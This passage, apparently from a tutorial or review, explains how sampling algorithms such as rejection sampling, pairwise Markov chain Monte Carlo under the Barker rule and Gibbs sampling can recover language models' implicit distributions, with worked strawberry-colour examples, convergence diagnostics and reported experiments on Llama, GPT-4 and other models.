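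The fair-coin flips also supply outside randomness, which would help even a model with none of its own. In one reply, Llama calculated that it should accept a 0 a third of the time, wrote that it had no random number generator, and rejected the flip because one third is less than one half. A model that always followed this rule would accept every proposal for a 60/40 coin and produce a 50/50 split, an error of 0.10, while always naming the likelier side gives an error of 0.40. Summed over all 101 coins, the errors would be 13.9 for the rule and 25.0 for naming the likelier side. The three larger models scored well below 13.9, so their accept decisions must have varied in a way that reduced the error. GPT-4.1-nano's score of 11.00 was not far below the fixed rule's.

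### The wording and the algorithm

Xiao and colleagues removed the random proposals to test how much of the gain came from the wording. Every prompt now proposed a 1, and they set the stated target so that the correct acceptance probability took the same 101 values. The task was again to flip a biased coin, but it was worded as rejection sampling. Llama's summed error was 11.86, compared with 19.81 for direct prompting, so the wording helped. The shrinkage factor averages 0.58 over the 101 coins, and multiplying 11.86 by it gives about 6.9. The full procedure scored 6.08, so by this rough calculation shrinkage accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

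The new wording alone raised GPT-4.1-nano's error from 21.00 to 26.68, while the full procedure lowered it to 11.00. The wording helped the other three models on average, but only the full procedure helped all four, which supports the conclusion that the algorithm is the main source of the gain.

Llama often left M out when it calculated the acceptance probability. When Xiao and colleagues told it how to include M, its calculations became correct but its error rose, from 11.86 to 18.45 with the fixed proposal and from 6.08 to 7.36 in the full procedure. Better arithmetic therefore does not explain why the original wording works better, and the reason remains unclear.

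The advantage is also proportionally smaller for more complicated targets. Xiao and colleagues asked Llama for the number of 1s in up to five flips, using 11 different coins. The average total variation distance fell from 0.12 under direct prompting to 0.05 with one flip, and from 0.37 to 0.25 with five. For a biased target, there is only one count that the model can always accept, either all 1s or all 0s. Five fair flips produce that count in one of 32 proposals on average, and the model has to randomise on the other 31. M can also reach 2 to the power of the number of flips, so ten flips could require 1,024 proposals per kept result, the same as ten features that are each acceptable over half their range.

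### When nobody has stated the target

All these experiments put the target in the prompt, so the model could read "0.75" and work out roughly how often to accept. No such number exists for a strawberry's colour, so the model would have to accept each colour in proportion to a distribution that nobody has written down. Success with coins does not show that it can. Xiao and colleagues leave targets defined only by a description or by examples to future work. They see some promise in Llama's being better at judging whether 100 flips came from a given coin than at producing such flips, but that task also stated the coin's probability.

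A researcher using direct sampling can check for the flat-region problem by submitting, say, 50 colours 20 times each, which takes 1,000 queries and gives a rough acceptance probability for each colour. If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the kept colours show only where the boundary between accepted and rejected colours lies. Intermediate values would be more encouraging, but they could still reflect noise or the wording of the question, so the check is worth repeating with a second wording.

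## How does a chain of pairwise choices sample from the model's distribution?

The answer to a yes-or-no question about one colour depends on the model's threshold for saying yes. Asking which of two colours suits a strawberry better removes the need for a threshold, and a series of such choices can show how probable the colours are relative to each other. The idea comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms for sampling from complicated distributions. These algorithms repeatedly propose a change to the current state and accept it with a calculated probability. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) replaced the calculation with a person's choice between two objects.

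Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, tested the method on a distribution they had taught to participants. Participants learned to recognise fish from a fish farm, whose heights followed a bell curve, and then chose which fish in each pair came from the farm. The average heights recovered from these choices were close to the taught ones, but the spreads tended to be too wide. The researchers excluded eight of the 50 participants because their chains of choices never crossed, so the results cover only people for whom the method had at least started to converge. The study also compared three wordings of the question: which fish came from the farm, which was a better example, and which was more likely to have come from the farm. None produced a mean or spread significantly different from the taught one, but with at most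 12 people per wording, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the participants. Nobody had taught it a known distribution of strawberry colours, so the result depends more on the assumptions behind the method.

### The algorithm and its proof

The chain starts from any colour x and repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a proposed colour x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′|x), which may depend on the current colour.
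2. The prompt lists the two colours as options A and B, in random order, and asks which "better matches" a strawberry.
3. GPT-4 answers A or B.
4. The chosen colour becomes the next state. If GPT-4 chooses the current colour, that colour counts again.

The repeats in step 4 matter because a colour's share of the sample depends on both how often the chain moves to that colour and how long it stays there.

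Let π be the distribution to recover, here p(x|c). The proof needs two assumptions. Proposals must be symmetric, so that q(x′|x) = q(x|x′), and the model must choose the proposal with the probability given by the Barker rule:

A(x′|x) = π(x′) / (π(x) + π(x′))

Suppose the current state already follows π. The probability of being at x and moving to x′ is then

π(x)·q(x′|x)·A(x′|x) = q(x′|x)·π(x)·π(x′) / (π(x) + π(x′))

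Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves from x to x′ are as common as moves back, a property called detailed balance. Every colour therefore gains as much probability as it loses, so the next state also follows π, which makes π a stationary distribution. If the chain can get from any colour to any other, π is the only stationary distribution, and the chain approaches it from any starting point.

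Standard algorithms more often use the Metropolis rule, which accepts every proposal at least as probable as the current state and accepts others with probability π(x′)/π(x). A respondent who doesn't know which option is current can't follow that rule. Their probabilities of choosing x and x′ from a given pair must add up to 1, and the Barker rule is the only one that meets this condition and satisfies detailed balance. According to *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026), using the Barker rule instead of the Metropolis rule at most doubles the variance of the resulting estimates in the long run.

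### Why would anyone choose this way?

Sanborn and Griffiths derived the rule from a guessing problem. One of two objects comes from the category and the other from a background distribution g, and either arrangement is equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x′ is the category member is

p(x′|c)·g(x) / (p(x′|c)·g(x) + p(x|c)·g(x′))

If g is the same for both objects, it cancels and leaves the Barker rule. If it differs, dividing through by g(x)·g(x′) gives a Barker rule for p(x|c)/g(x). A respondent who treated g as the distribution of colours among all objects would then choose common colours too rarely. Yes-or-no judgements can have the same problem.

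The chooser must also pick each option as often as they believe it is correct. Someone who thinks x′ is 80% likely to be the category member would maximise their score by choosing it every time, but the Barker rule requires them to choose it 80% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. People often do this. Language models told to give one answer 40% of the time and another 60% of the time in most cases gave the second every time.

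A language model's choices vary because it samples its answers. When it answers with a single token at a temperature of 1, its odds of answering A over B are exp(z_A − z_B), where z is a token's score. If each score depended only on the colour listed under that letter, the choices would follow the Barker rule for a distribution proportional to exp(z). Cherep and colleagues make an equivalent assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two items' hidden utilities determines the probability of choosing each. The distribution implied by these choices may still differ from the one the researcher wants.

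### A three-colour example

In the strawberry example from the discussion of direct sampling, the probabilities are 60% for deep red, 30% for bright red and 10% for orange-red. At each step, the program proposes one of the other two colours with equal probability. From deep red, it proposes bright red half the time, and the model accepts with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), so the chain makes this move with probability 0.167. The other transition probabilities are calculated in the same way.

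| Current colour | Next: deep red | Next: bright red | Next: orange-red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep red | 0.762 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| Bright red | 0.333 | 0.542 | 0.125 |
| Orange-red | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.196 |

Moves from deep red to bright red have probability 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.10, and moves back have probability 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.10, so detailed balance holds for this pair.

A chain that starts at orange-red, the least probable colour, has probabilities of 0.43, 0.38 and 0.20 for the three colours after one step. After three steps they are 0.57, 0.32 and 0.10, and after five they are within 0.005 of the target.

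### Burn-in, autocorrelation and R-hat

The early states of a chain still reflect its starting point, so researchers usually discard them as "burn-in". Sanborn and Griffiths dropped the first 20 or so trials of each fish chain, and Sanborn and colleagues dropped 250 when people chose between stick-figure animals with nine adjustable parameters. Zhu and colleagues used chains of 500 samples to calculate their distances from people, so any early states that still depended on the random starting colour would have affected the result.

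Even after burn-in, each state resembles the one before it. Autocorrelation is the correlation between states a given number of steps apart. In the three-colour example, the autocorrelation of being at deep red is 0.40 after one step and 0.17 after two. Higher autocorrelation means a smaller effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would give as much information as the chain.

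R-hat measures how closely separate chains agree. Let W be the average variance within the chains and V the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains, R-hat is approximately √((W + V)/W), which is 1 when the averages are identical. Zhu and colleagues took a value of 1.1 or less as a sign of convergence, and found that GPT-4's pairwise chain converged more slowly than its Gibbs chain. This threshold is fairly loose, since at 1.1 the standard deviation of the chains' averages can still be 0.46 times the standard deviation within each chain.

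Cherep and colleagues report these measures for four models that judged images. Their chains change one feature at a time, but each step is still a choice between two items. The median R-hat, median acceptance and average one-step autocorrelation below come from their art images, where the models differed most.

| Model | R-hat | Autocorrelation | Share of proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
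| GPT-5.4 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.56 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The proposals were uniform, so accepting one gave the feature a value mostly unrelated to its old one, while rejecting one left the value unchanged. The autocorrelation is therefore close to the share of rejected proposals. An R-hat of 1.60 means the chains' averages varied more than the states within a typical chain, so the Qwen and Gemini results for many art features still depended on where the chains started.

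A low R-hat can also be misleading. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show that the traditional R-hat can miss a failure to converge when the chains have different variances or the distribution has a heavy tail, where extreme values are fairly common. They propose a version based on the ranks of the values. In *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) refine R-hat further but still call diagnosing convergence an essentially unsolved problem. Hues of 5 and 355 are also nearly the same red but far apart as numbers, so an R-hat calculated from raw hues could be wrong about how well strawberry chains agree.

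### When choices are too sharp

Suppose the model favours the more probable colour more strongly than the Barker rule allows. Sanborn and Griffiths describe this with an exponent γ:

A(x′|x) = π(x′)^γ / (π(x)^γ + π(x′)^γ)

This is the Barker rule with π^γ in place of π, so the same proof applies and the chain converges to π^γ, rescaled to add up to 1. With γ = 3, the three reds have weights of 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, so orange-red falls from one colour in ten to one in 250. With γ = ½, the result is flatter than π, at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Both values of γ keep the colours in the same order but get the spread wrong. For a bell curve, γ = 3 shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7.

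A γ below 1 could explain why some of the recovered fish heights were too spread out. Sanborn and colleagues think imprecise perception is a more likely cause, because the spread was overestimated only when the taught spread was narrow.

A respondent with distribution π and γ = 3 has the same choice probabilities as one with a distribution proportional to π³ and γ = 1, so researchers cannot tell them apart from pairwise choices alone, however many queries they run. They could estimate γ by stating a known distribution in the prompt, much as the fish experiments taught one, but γ might be different when the model judges strawberries.

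Cherep and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining the target as whatever distribution the choices imply, so γ equals 1. This definition is consistent, but it makes differences between models harder to interpret. They suggest that Qwen and Gemini accept few proposals because these models may have more decisive priors. But the two models could instead have priors as broad as the other models' and pick the more probable option more consistently.

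For a one-token answer, a temperature of T divides the scores, and therefore the log-odds, by T, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles γ and a temperature of 2 halves it. Even at a temperature of 1, γ may not be 1.

In the extreme case, the model always chooses the more probable colour. The three-colour chain then moves up to deep red and stays there. In a larger space with small proposals, the chain climbs to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Either way, it finds a typical colour but doesn't show how probability is distributed around it. R-hat may not reveal the failure, because chains that have climbed to the same peak produce similar samples.

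### Letting the program supply the randomness

Choi and colleagues designed a version for models that give fixed answers. The program draws a price V uniformly between $0 and $100 and offers the model a bet at that price, which pays $100 if the proposed item is the right one. A model that gives the item a 0.7 probability of being right should take the bet whenever V is below $70. It therefore accepts 70% of the time, even though its answer at any given price is fixed.

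The bet has to match the guessing problem behind the Barker rule, in which one option is real and the other is fake. Choi and colleagues described the options this way in one set of prompts, but when they asked for samples from a bell curve, the bet was on which option was "more plausible". A model that can compute the curve can identify the more plausible option with certainty, so it should accept a bet on that option at any price below $100. The chain would then move to the curve's peak again.

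Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to accept and reject at random. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a larger model that reasons before it answers, came closer to the bell curve, sometimes by comparing the two densities. In one reply it calculated that the more plausible value was 2.7% more probable than the other, then gave the bet a 52.74% chance of winning. The arithmetic was slightly off, since the Barker rule gives 50.7%, but the model treated the question as uncertain, as the method requires.

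### What does random option order fix?

Language models may also favour an option because of its position. Suppose a model follows the Barker rule, except that it adds 2 to the log-odds of the option listed first. This multiplies that option's odds by e², or about 7.4. If one colour is four times as probable as another, the odds of the model choosing it are about 30 to 1 when it is listed first (a probability of 0.967) and 0.54 to 1 when it is listed second (0.351).

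The table shows how a chain moving between these two colours behaves under different ways of ordering them. The odds in the last column are calculated from unrounded probabilities.

| Order of the options | Better colour accepted | Worse colour accepted | Odds in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Proposal always first | 0.967 | 0.649 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Proposal always second | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.7 to 1 |
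| Random order | 0.659 | 0.341 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Both orders, accepted only if chosen twice | 0.340 | 0.021 | 16 to 1 |

A fixed order can make the distribution too flat or too sharp, depending on whether the proposal is listed first or second. Zhu et al. and Cherep et al. randomise the order for every query, so position doesn't consistently favour either option. But a strong preference in one order and the reverse preference in the other average to a weak one, so the recovered distribution is flatter than the model's own.

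Asking in both orders takes twice as many queries but removes the position bias, provided that the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of every pair. If the chain moves only when the model chooses the proposal both times, the two position effects cancel and the odds become the square of the true odds. The chain then samples from π², as it would with γ = 2. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 2 would bring this back to π, if the interface allows that setting.

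Random order creates a further problem with three or more items. Under the Barker rule, odds must multiply. If deep red beats bright red by 2 to 1 and bright red beats orange-red by 3 to 1, deep red must beat orange-red by 6 to 1. With the same position bias and random order, the first two odds become 1.35 to 1 and 1.65 to 1, which would imply 2.23 to 1 for the third pair, but the actual odds are 2.48 to 1. No distribution π can produce all three odds, even though the model started with a coherent distribution.

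The chain still converges, to roughly 0.47, 0.34 and 0.20 if the researcher's program proposes all pairs equally often. But because detailed balance no longer holds, the stationary distribution could also depend on how often the program proposes each pair. A check for this problem needs at least three colours, because with only two, any probability of choosing one over the other fits some π. Some respondents may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

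### How far should each proposal go?

If the assumptions hold, the chain converges to the same distribution under any symmetric proposal distribution that lets it reach every colour. After only a few hundred queries, however, the result still depends heavily on the choice of proposals.

Zhu and colleagues drew 90% of their proposals from a bell curve centred on the current colour. Its variance was 30 in each dimension, so the typical change was √30, or about 5.5 units, in each of hue, saturation and lightness. They drew the other 10% uniformly from the whole colour space. Both kinds of proposal, and therefore the mixture, are symmetric away from the edges of the space.

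A chain with small steps moves slowly because the steps often cancel out. If the chain accepts moves in either direction equally often, the variance of its total change in hue grows by 30 with each accepted step. The standard deviation reaches 180, half the hue range, after 180²/30 = 1,080 accepted steps. Under the Barker rule, a proposal as probable as the current colour is accepted half the time, so this would take over 2,000 queries, but each GPT-4 chain had 500. For lightness, the standard deviation reaches half the range after only about 83 accepted steps, because that scale runs to 100 and the step size is the same.

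A chain can move faster if the model consistently chooses the slightly redder colour, but choices between two blues may do little to guide it. The uniform jumps help here. A run of 500 queries contains about 50 of them, so if strawberry colours fill 2% of the space, one jump on average lands among them, though there is a 36% chance that none does.

Separate peaks are harder to sample. Suppose the pale green of unripe strawberries fills 1% of the space, far from the reds. Uniform jumps would propose a color there in only about two chains in five, and the model might reject it. Four chains that all stayed among the reds could have an R-hat near 1 while missing the green. Sanborn and colleagues added large jumps to the local proposals but still saw poor mixing in an experiment on fruit, where red and green apples may form separate peaks. They suggest running chains at different values of γ and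 occasionally swapping their states, because flatter distributions are easier to cross. With people, this would mean changing the instructions or rewards, but with some language models it only requires changing the temperature.

The share of accepted proposals helps in choosing a step size. Tiny steps are often accepted but barely move the chain, while huge steps mostly land on implausible colours and are rejected. Sanborn and colleagues aimed for an acceptance rate of 20% to 40%, a range based on the Metropolis rule. *Optimal Scaling of MCMC Beyond Metropolis* (2021) puts the theoretical optimum at about 16% for the Barker rule, compared with 23% for Metropolis.

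Tuning the step size to a target acceptance rate can go wrong. Cherep and colleagues tried bell-curve proposals for images of faces and adjusted the step size during burn-in to reach 27% acceptance. The step size often collapsed to a tenth of the slider's range or less, yet acceptance stayed between 5% and 15%, and R-hat frequently exceeded 1.5. They explain that large moves left the region of good matches and that even small ones changed the match sharply. Under the Barker rule, acceptance should approach one half as the two images become indistinguishable. A model that makes nearly fixed choices and has already reached a peak would also be expected to produce such low rates at small steps. Uniform proposals worked better, and the best bell-curve result, an R-hat of 1.06, came from steps almost as wide as the slider.

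A chain also needs a rule for proposals that fall outside the space. At lightness 100, half of its bell-curve proposals are out of range. Redrawing until one falls inside doubles the probability of every proposal that remains, so the chain moves away from the edge too often. It would then give pure white only half the weight it should have relative to colours in the middle, a serious error for an object such as eggshell. Sanborn and colleagues instead reject out-of-range proposals automatically and count the current state again, which preserves detailed balance and needs no answer from the participant. Their animal chains gained between about 250 and 1,200 extra states per session this way, in addition to 999 actual choices.

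When local proposals change all d features at once, steps must shrink in proportion to 1/√d and convergence time grows in proportion to d, a standard result that Cherep and colleagues cite. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, the 2020 paper that supplied the human strawberry colours, Harrison and colleagues also note that a choice between two options gives relatively little information per trial, and they have participants adjust one feature at a time instead.

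## What changes when the chain updates one feature at a time?

A choice between two colours carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among 360 positions on a hue slider can carry up to 8.5 bits. *Gibbs Sampling with People* takes advantage of this by using sliders. The participant sees a single colour, moves a slider that changes only its hue, and stops where the colour best matches the word "strawberry". The next question keeps the new hue and offers a slider for saturation, the one after that offers a slider for lightness, and then the cycle returns to hue.

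The procedure imitates Gibbs sampling, a standard algorithm for distributions over several features. Each step updates one feature, xₖ, by drawing a new value from π(xₖ|x₋ₖ), its conditional distribution given the current values of all the other features, x₋ₖ. If the current state follows π, the other features follow π(x₋ₖ), and multiplying this by π(xₖ|x₋ₖ) gives π(x), so the next state also follows π. The procedure has no accept-or-reject step and doesn't require the researcher to choose a step size.

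*Bayesian Calibration to Address the Challenge of Antimicrobial Resistance* points out that Gibbs sampling can be inefficient when features depend strongly on each other. Suppose 89.8% of strawberry colours are medium red (ripe), 10% are pale green (unripe), 0.1% are pale red and 0.1% are medium green. To get from ripe to unripe, the chain must pass through one of the two rare combinations. From medium red, an update to hue draws green with probability 0.001/0.899, or about one in 900, and an update to lightness draws pale with the same probability. A chain that starts at medium red therefore has a 57% chance of staying there for 500 updates. A pairwise chain could propose both changes at once.

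### Where people put the slider

Harrison and colleagues assume that a participant gives each slider position i a utility ℓᵢ plus some random noise, then picks the position with the highest total. If the noise is independent across positions and follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing position i is

exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ)

where γ is larger when there is less noise. If the utility is the logarithm of p(x|c), the chain converges to p(x|c)^γ, rescaled to add up to 1. With only two positions, the formula becomes the pairwise choice rule with the same exponent, so a slider doesn't solve the problem of choices that are too sharp. Independent noise is also a doubtful assumption, since neighbouring positions look almost identical and probably attract similar errors.

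The colour experiment compared the two methods on eight words, with five chains of 30 steps for each word and method. A different person made each step in a chain, so the chains reflect a group's judgements. New participants then rated how well each resulting colour matched its word, from 1 to 4. The slider chains reached higher ratings sooner, while the pairwise chains produced many colours that had little to do with the word.

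This result held in several follow-up checks. Slider answers take longer than choices, but the slider chains still did better when Harrison and colleagues compared the methods by participants' time. Varying the pairwise chain's typical step from 10 to 50 units made little difference, and neither did asking for the most likely or most typical colour instead of the best match.

A method could also get high ratings by finding the peak of a distribution and missing its spread. To check for this, the researchers collected ratings for 4,000 random colours and compared the resulting hue distributions with those from the chains. The pairwise chains had extra peaks in the wrong places, such as red for grass and blue for lemon, so their distributions were not simply broader. However, thirty choices is a short run from a random starting colour, so some of these peaks may be left over from the start.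 The experiment is good evidence that sliders reach the right region faster, but it doesn't show where longer pairwise chains would settle.

A third set of chains averaged ten slider settings at each step, which raised the ratings further. Averaging also narrows the distribution. For a bell curve, the average of ten independent settings has a tenth of the variance, which has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten. Harrison and colleagues describe this as a shift from sampling towards optimisation. Zhu and colleagues, who use these chains as their human reference, say they average five people's settings, but the original paper gives ten for the colour experiment. Averaging ten settings shrinks the standard deviation of each step by a factor of 3.2, whereas averaging five would shrink it by a factor of 2.2.

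### Filling in a missing number

For GPT-4, Zhu and colleagues replaced the slider with a prompt that gives a colour code with one value marked as unknown, such as [270, 50, "unknown"], and asks for an integer that makes the code match a strawberry "as well as possible". The program inserts GPT-4's answer and marks the next value as unknown. The chains typically converged within ten iterations, much sooner than the pairwise chains.

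Some of that difference may come from the pairwise chain's step size. Most of its proposals for GPT-4 moved each colour value by about 5.5 units, compared with 30 in the human experiment. When people made the choices, chains with a step size of 10 often failed to reach the right kind of colour within 30 iterations.

Fast convergence doesn't show that the fill-in chain has recovered p(x|c). The chain does so only if GPT-4's number is a random draw from the conditional distribution, but the prompt asks for the best value. If GPT-4 always gave that value, all four chains could reach the same peak and agree almost immediately. The same failure can go unnoticed in a pairwise chain that favours the more probable option too strongly.

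The task's wording can make it more like prediction. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants saw a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles with one tile covered. They chose the colour that would make the board fit "a very simple rule", and the next participant saw the completed board with a different tile covered. Each sample required a full pass through the 16 tiles.

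### Choosing between two images

Filling in a number works for colour codes because GPT-4 can interpret a lightness of 50. Cherep and colleagues studied images controlled by ten sliders on an image generator. For faces, one slider added eyeglasses and another added a smile. A model can't determine how a setting of 0.7 will look until the generator has produced the image.

Having the model operate the sliders itself, as people do, was impractical. Each adjustment needed a new image and another round of conversation, and nothing limited the number of rounds. The models moved the sliders back and forth, tried the ends of the range, and made arbitrarily small adjustments in either direction.

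Cherep and colleagues therefore kept the one-feature updates but replaced the slider with a choice:

1. The program takes the next feature in a fixed order and draws a new value for it uniformly from the slider's range. The other nine features keep their values.
2. The generator makes an image with the current settings and another with the proposed ones.
3. The prompt shows both images in random order and asks which better matches a concept, such as "trustworthy".
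4. The settings of the chosen image become the next state.

One pass through the ten features takes ten queries. The image chosen in each comparison becomes the current image in the next, so a pass needs about 11 images instead of 20.

The chain still moves less when the model chooses between the current value and a proposed one than when it fills in a value itself. Suppose the good values cover a fifth of a slider's range, all equally good, and the model rejects everything else. One proposal in five is good, and the model picks it over the current value half the time, so the feature changes once in ten queries on average. Drawing directly from the conditional distribution would change it nearly every time.

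The image chain needs the Barker rule to hold only for pairs of images that differ in one feature, whereas an ordinary pairwise chain needs it to hold for every pair it might propose. If each slider had ten positions, there would be 10 billion possible images, but each would differ from only 90 others in a single feature.

These comparisons should also be easier to judge, because each slider is built to change a separate visual property, and Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that model judgements get worse when several attributes matter at once. In a check with plain colour tiles, Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images, made choices that led to the expected colours for all eight words from the human experiment. This confirms that the procedure can find typical colours, but not that it gets their spread right.

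The weaker assumption still requires one set of utilities to explain the choices on all ten sliders, and a model's answers about different features may not be consistent enough for that.

### When the conditional distributions are incompatible

Suppose a strawberry's colour has only two features, hue (red or green) and lightness (medium or pale), which match if the colour is medium red or pale green. When the model chooses the hue given the lightness, the two match 90% of the time. When it chooses the lightness given the hue, it picks medium or pale with equal probability, regardless of the hue.

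If lightness doesn't depend on hue, hue can't depend on lightness, so no joint distribution fits both of the model's conditional distributions. Statisticians call such conditional distributions incompatible. The chain still runs, but its result depends on the order of the updates and on when the researcher records the state.

| When the program records a state | Share of states that match |
|---|---|
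| After updating lightness, then hue | 90% |
| After updating hue, then lightness | 50% |
| After updating one feature chosen at random | 70% |

These figures would still differ with more queries. In any fixed order, the long-run distribution exactly reproduces the conditional distribution that the chain uses last. *Integrated organic inference (IOI)* (2020) describes this general result. Randomly choosing which feature to update mixes the two cases equally, so hue matches lightness 70% of the time whichever feature one conditions on. The mixture therefore does not exactly reproduce either of the model's conditional distributions.

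*Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (Muré, 2017) shows that the mixture is still the best compromise in one sense. Muré measures how far a candidate joint distribution is from those produced by combining each set of conditionals with the candidate's own frequencies for the other features. In the strawberry example, if a is the share of matching colours, the total squared difference is (0.9 − a)² + (0.5 − a)², which is 0.08 at a = 0.7 and 0.16 at either 0.5 or 0.9. But 70% would be a poor description of the model, because the model never gives that figure in answer to either question.

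With two features that each have two values, the researcher can check for incompatibility directly by comparing two odds ratios, which are equal in any joint distribution. The odds of red over green are 9 to 1 when the lightness is medium and 1 to 9 when it is pale, so the first odds ratio is 81. The odds of medium over pale are even for both hues, so the second is 1, and the conditional distributions are incompatible.

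### Large Language Gibbs

Choi and colleagues apply the method to sets of variables that a prompt describes in words. In their example, the variables are a cat's breed, coat, age and hours of sleep per day. The model first fills in all four. The program then picks one at random, removes its value, lists the other three in a random order, and has the model continue the text with a new value. Shuffling the list averages out the effect of its order.

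A simpler alternative is to have the model write all the values once, in random order. Choi and colleagues prove that the Gibbs chain converges to the distribution this method samples from under two conditions. The model's prediction of a variable must not depend on the order in which the prompt lists the other variables, and the probability of a complete set of values must not depend on which variable comes last.

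The strawberry example breaks the second condition. If the model chooses the first feature's value by a fair coin flip, the probability of medium red is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with hue last and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with lightness last. Choi and colleagues say that the conditions do not hold in general. When they fail, random-order generation also depends on guesses from partial information, such as a guess about the cat's coat with no other information about the cat. The long-run behaviour of the Gibbs chain depends only on predictions that use every other variable. Choi and colleagues hypothesise that these predictions reflect a model's knowledge more faithfully than a single pass does.

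Two variants are meant for models with poorly calibrated answers, a common problem after instruction tuning. The Barker variant applies the image procedure to text: the program draws a candidate value for one variable, and the model chooses between it and the current value, given the other variables. The gambling variant replaces this choice with the bet described for pairwise chains, so the program supplies the randomness.

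### Tests on known distributions

Choi and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B for samples from a uniform distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and from a standard normal distribution. Their Gibbs chain had 16 variables, each meant to be an independent draw, and they replaced either one or four at a time. They compared the chain with requesting samples in separate calls and as a single list, collecting 256 samples in each of 25 runs.

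With the base model, separate calls gave strongly biased distributions, and values in the lists were highly autocorrelated. The Gibbs samples were closer to the target than those from separate calls and less autocorrelated than the lists. Gibbs sampling took 228 calls, including the burn-in, when it replaced four values at a time and 612 when it replaced one, compared with 256 for the separate calls.

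The other 15 values help, which is odd because they should make no difference to an independent draw. A model that ignored them would presumably be as biased as it is in separate calls, so the improvement seems to come from a dependence that a perfect sampler would not have. The values may show the model what a typical spread looks like, or lead it to avoid numbers already on the list.

The instruction-tuned version of Llama was more biased, and the bias carried over to its lists and Gibbs samples. Two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters, one base and one instruction-tuned, behaved similarly. On a harder target with two peaks, the benefit of Gibbs sampling was less clear.

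The gambling variant failed because the instruction-tuned Llama's bets seemed random. If acceptance doesn't depend on the candidate, the chain reproduces the proposal distribution. The proposals were uniform, so such a model would appear to pass the uniform test, and only a non-uniform target such as the bell curve would reveal the problem.

### Consistent labels and synthetic data

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues used questions with correct answers. They took 256 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 256 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each question came with four proposed answers, and the model had to label each one true or false. The variables were the labels of 64 answers at a time. When the model reconsidered one label, the prompt showed the other 63 answers with their current labels, so the label could change to fit them. Both methods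 below generated 25 sets of labels and took a majority vote.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | TruthfulQA | 0.720 | 0.744 |
| Llama 8B, base | GSM8K | 0.792 | 0.888 |
| OLMo 32B, base | TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.776 |
| OLMo 32B, base | GSM8K | 0.803 | 0.869 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 0.822 | 0.843 |
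| OLMo 32B, instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA | 0.818 | 0.835 |
| OLMo 32B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 0.922 | 0.922 |

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains from Gibbs sampling. With 100 random-order sets instead of 25, base Llama reached only 0.728 on TruthfulQA and 0.799 on GSM8K. Those runs took 16 and 27 minutes, compared with 9 and 36 for Gibbs sampling. The advantage depends on showing the model many labels at once. With four labels at a time, Gibbs sampling was slightly less accurate than random-order generation for base OLMo on TruthfulQA, at 0.664 against 0.680.

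These scores support the idea that predictions made with full context contain more of the model's knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the chain recovers the model's distribution, because a majority vote keeps only the more common label, not its frequency. The experiments also cycled through the variables in order by default, while the theoretical result covers random selection. When the conditionals are incompatible, the two update orders can give different distributions.

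In the last experiment, Choi and colleagues used data generated by the chain to help recover Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. One network relates tuberculosis patients' age, sex, location and type of disease to whether they survived. Given only a description of the variables, base Llama generated 200 synthetic records for each network. A standard algorithm then learned each network from these records, counted at half weight, and 100 records simulated from the published network. The table gives the average number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the learned diagram into the published one, so lower is better.

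| Network | Variables | No synthetic data | Random order | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 5 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 3.34 | 2.89 | 2.69 |
| Disputed1 | 11 | 25.51 | 15.47 | 14.02 |
| ConsequenceCovid | 15 | 33.47 | 31.70 | 31.99 |

Synthetic data from either method helped, and Gibbs sampling did better than random-order generation on three of the four networks. Most of these differences are small, and each figure comes from only three runs. The largest gain, on Disputed1, came mainly from adding synthetic data, whichever method produced it.

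The method failed on a fifth network, about algae in water, which the learning algorithm recovered better without the synthetic records. The network's variables had names such as "C", "DO" and "Te", and their only values were "low" and "high", so the description gave the model little to connect with what it knew about water quality.

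## Can a model's own estimates, fed back to it, reveal its prior?

A Gibbs chain can also alternate between a guess and the evidence for it, as in iterated in-context learning. In the lifespan example from Zhu and Griffiths, the model predicts that a random 20-year-old man will live to 65. The program draws an age uniformly between 1 and 65 and gets 51. The model predicts 78 for a 51-year-old, the next draw is 32, and the model predicts 89 for a 32-year-old. After enough rounds, the predictions should follow the model's prior for men's lifespans.

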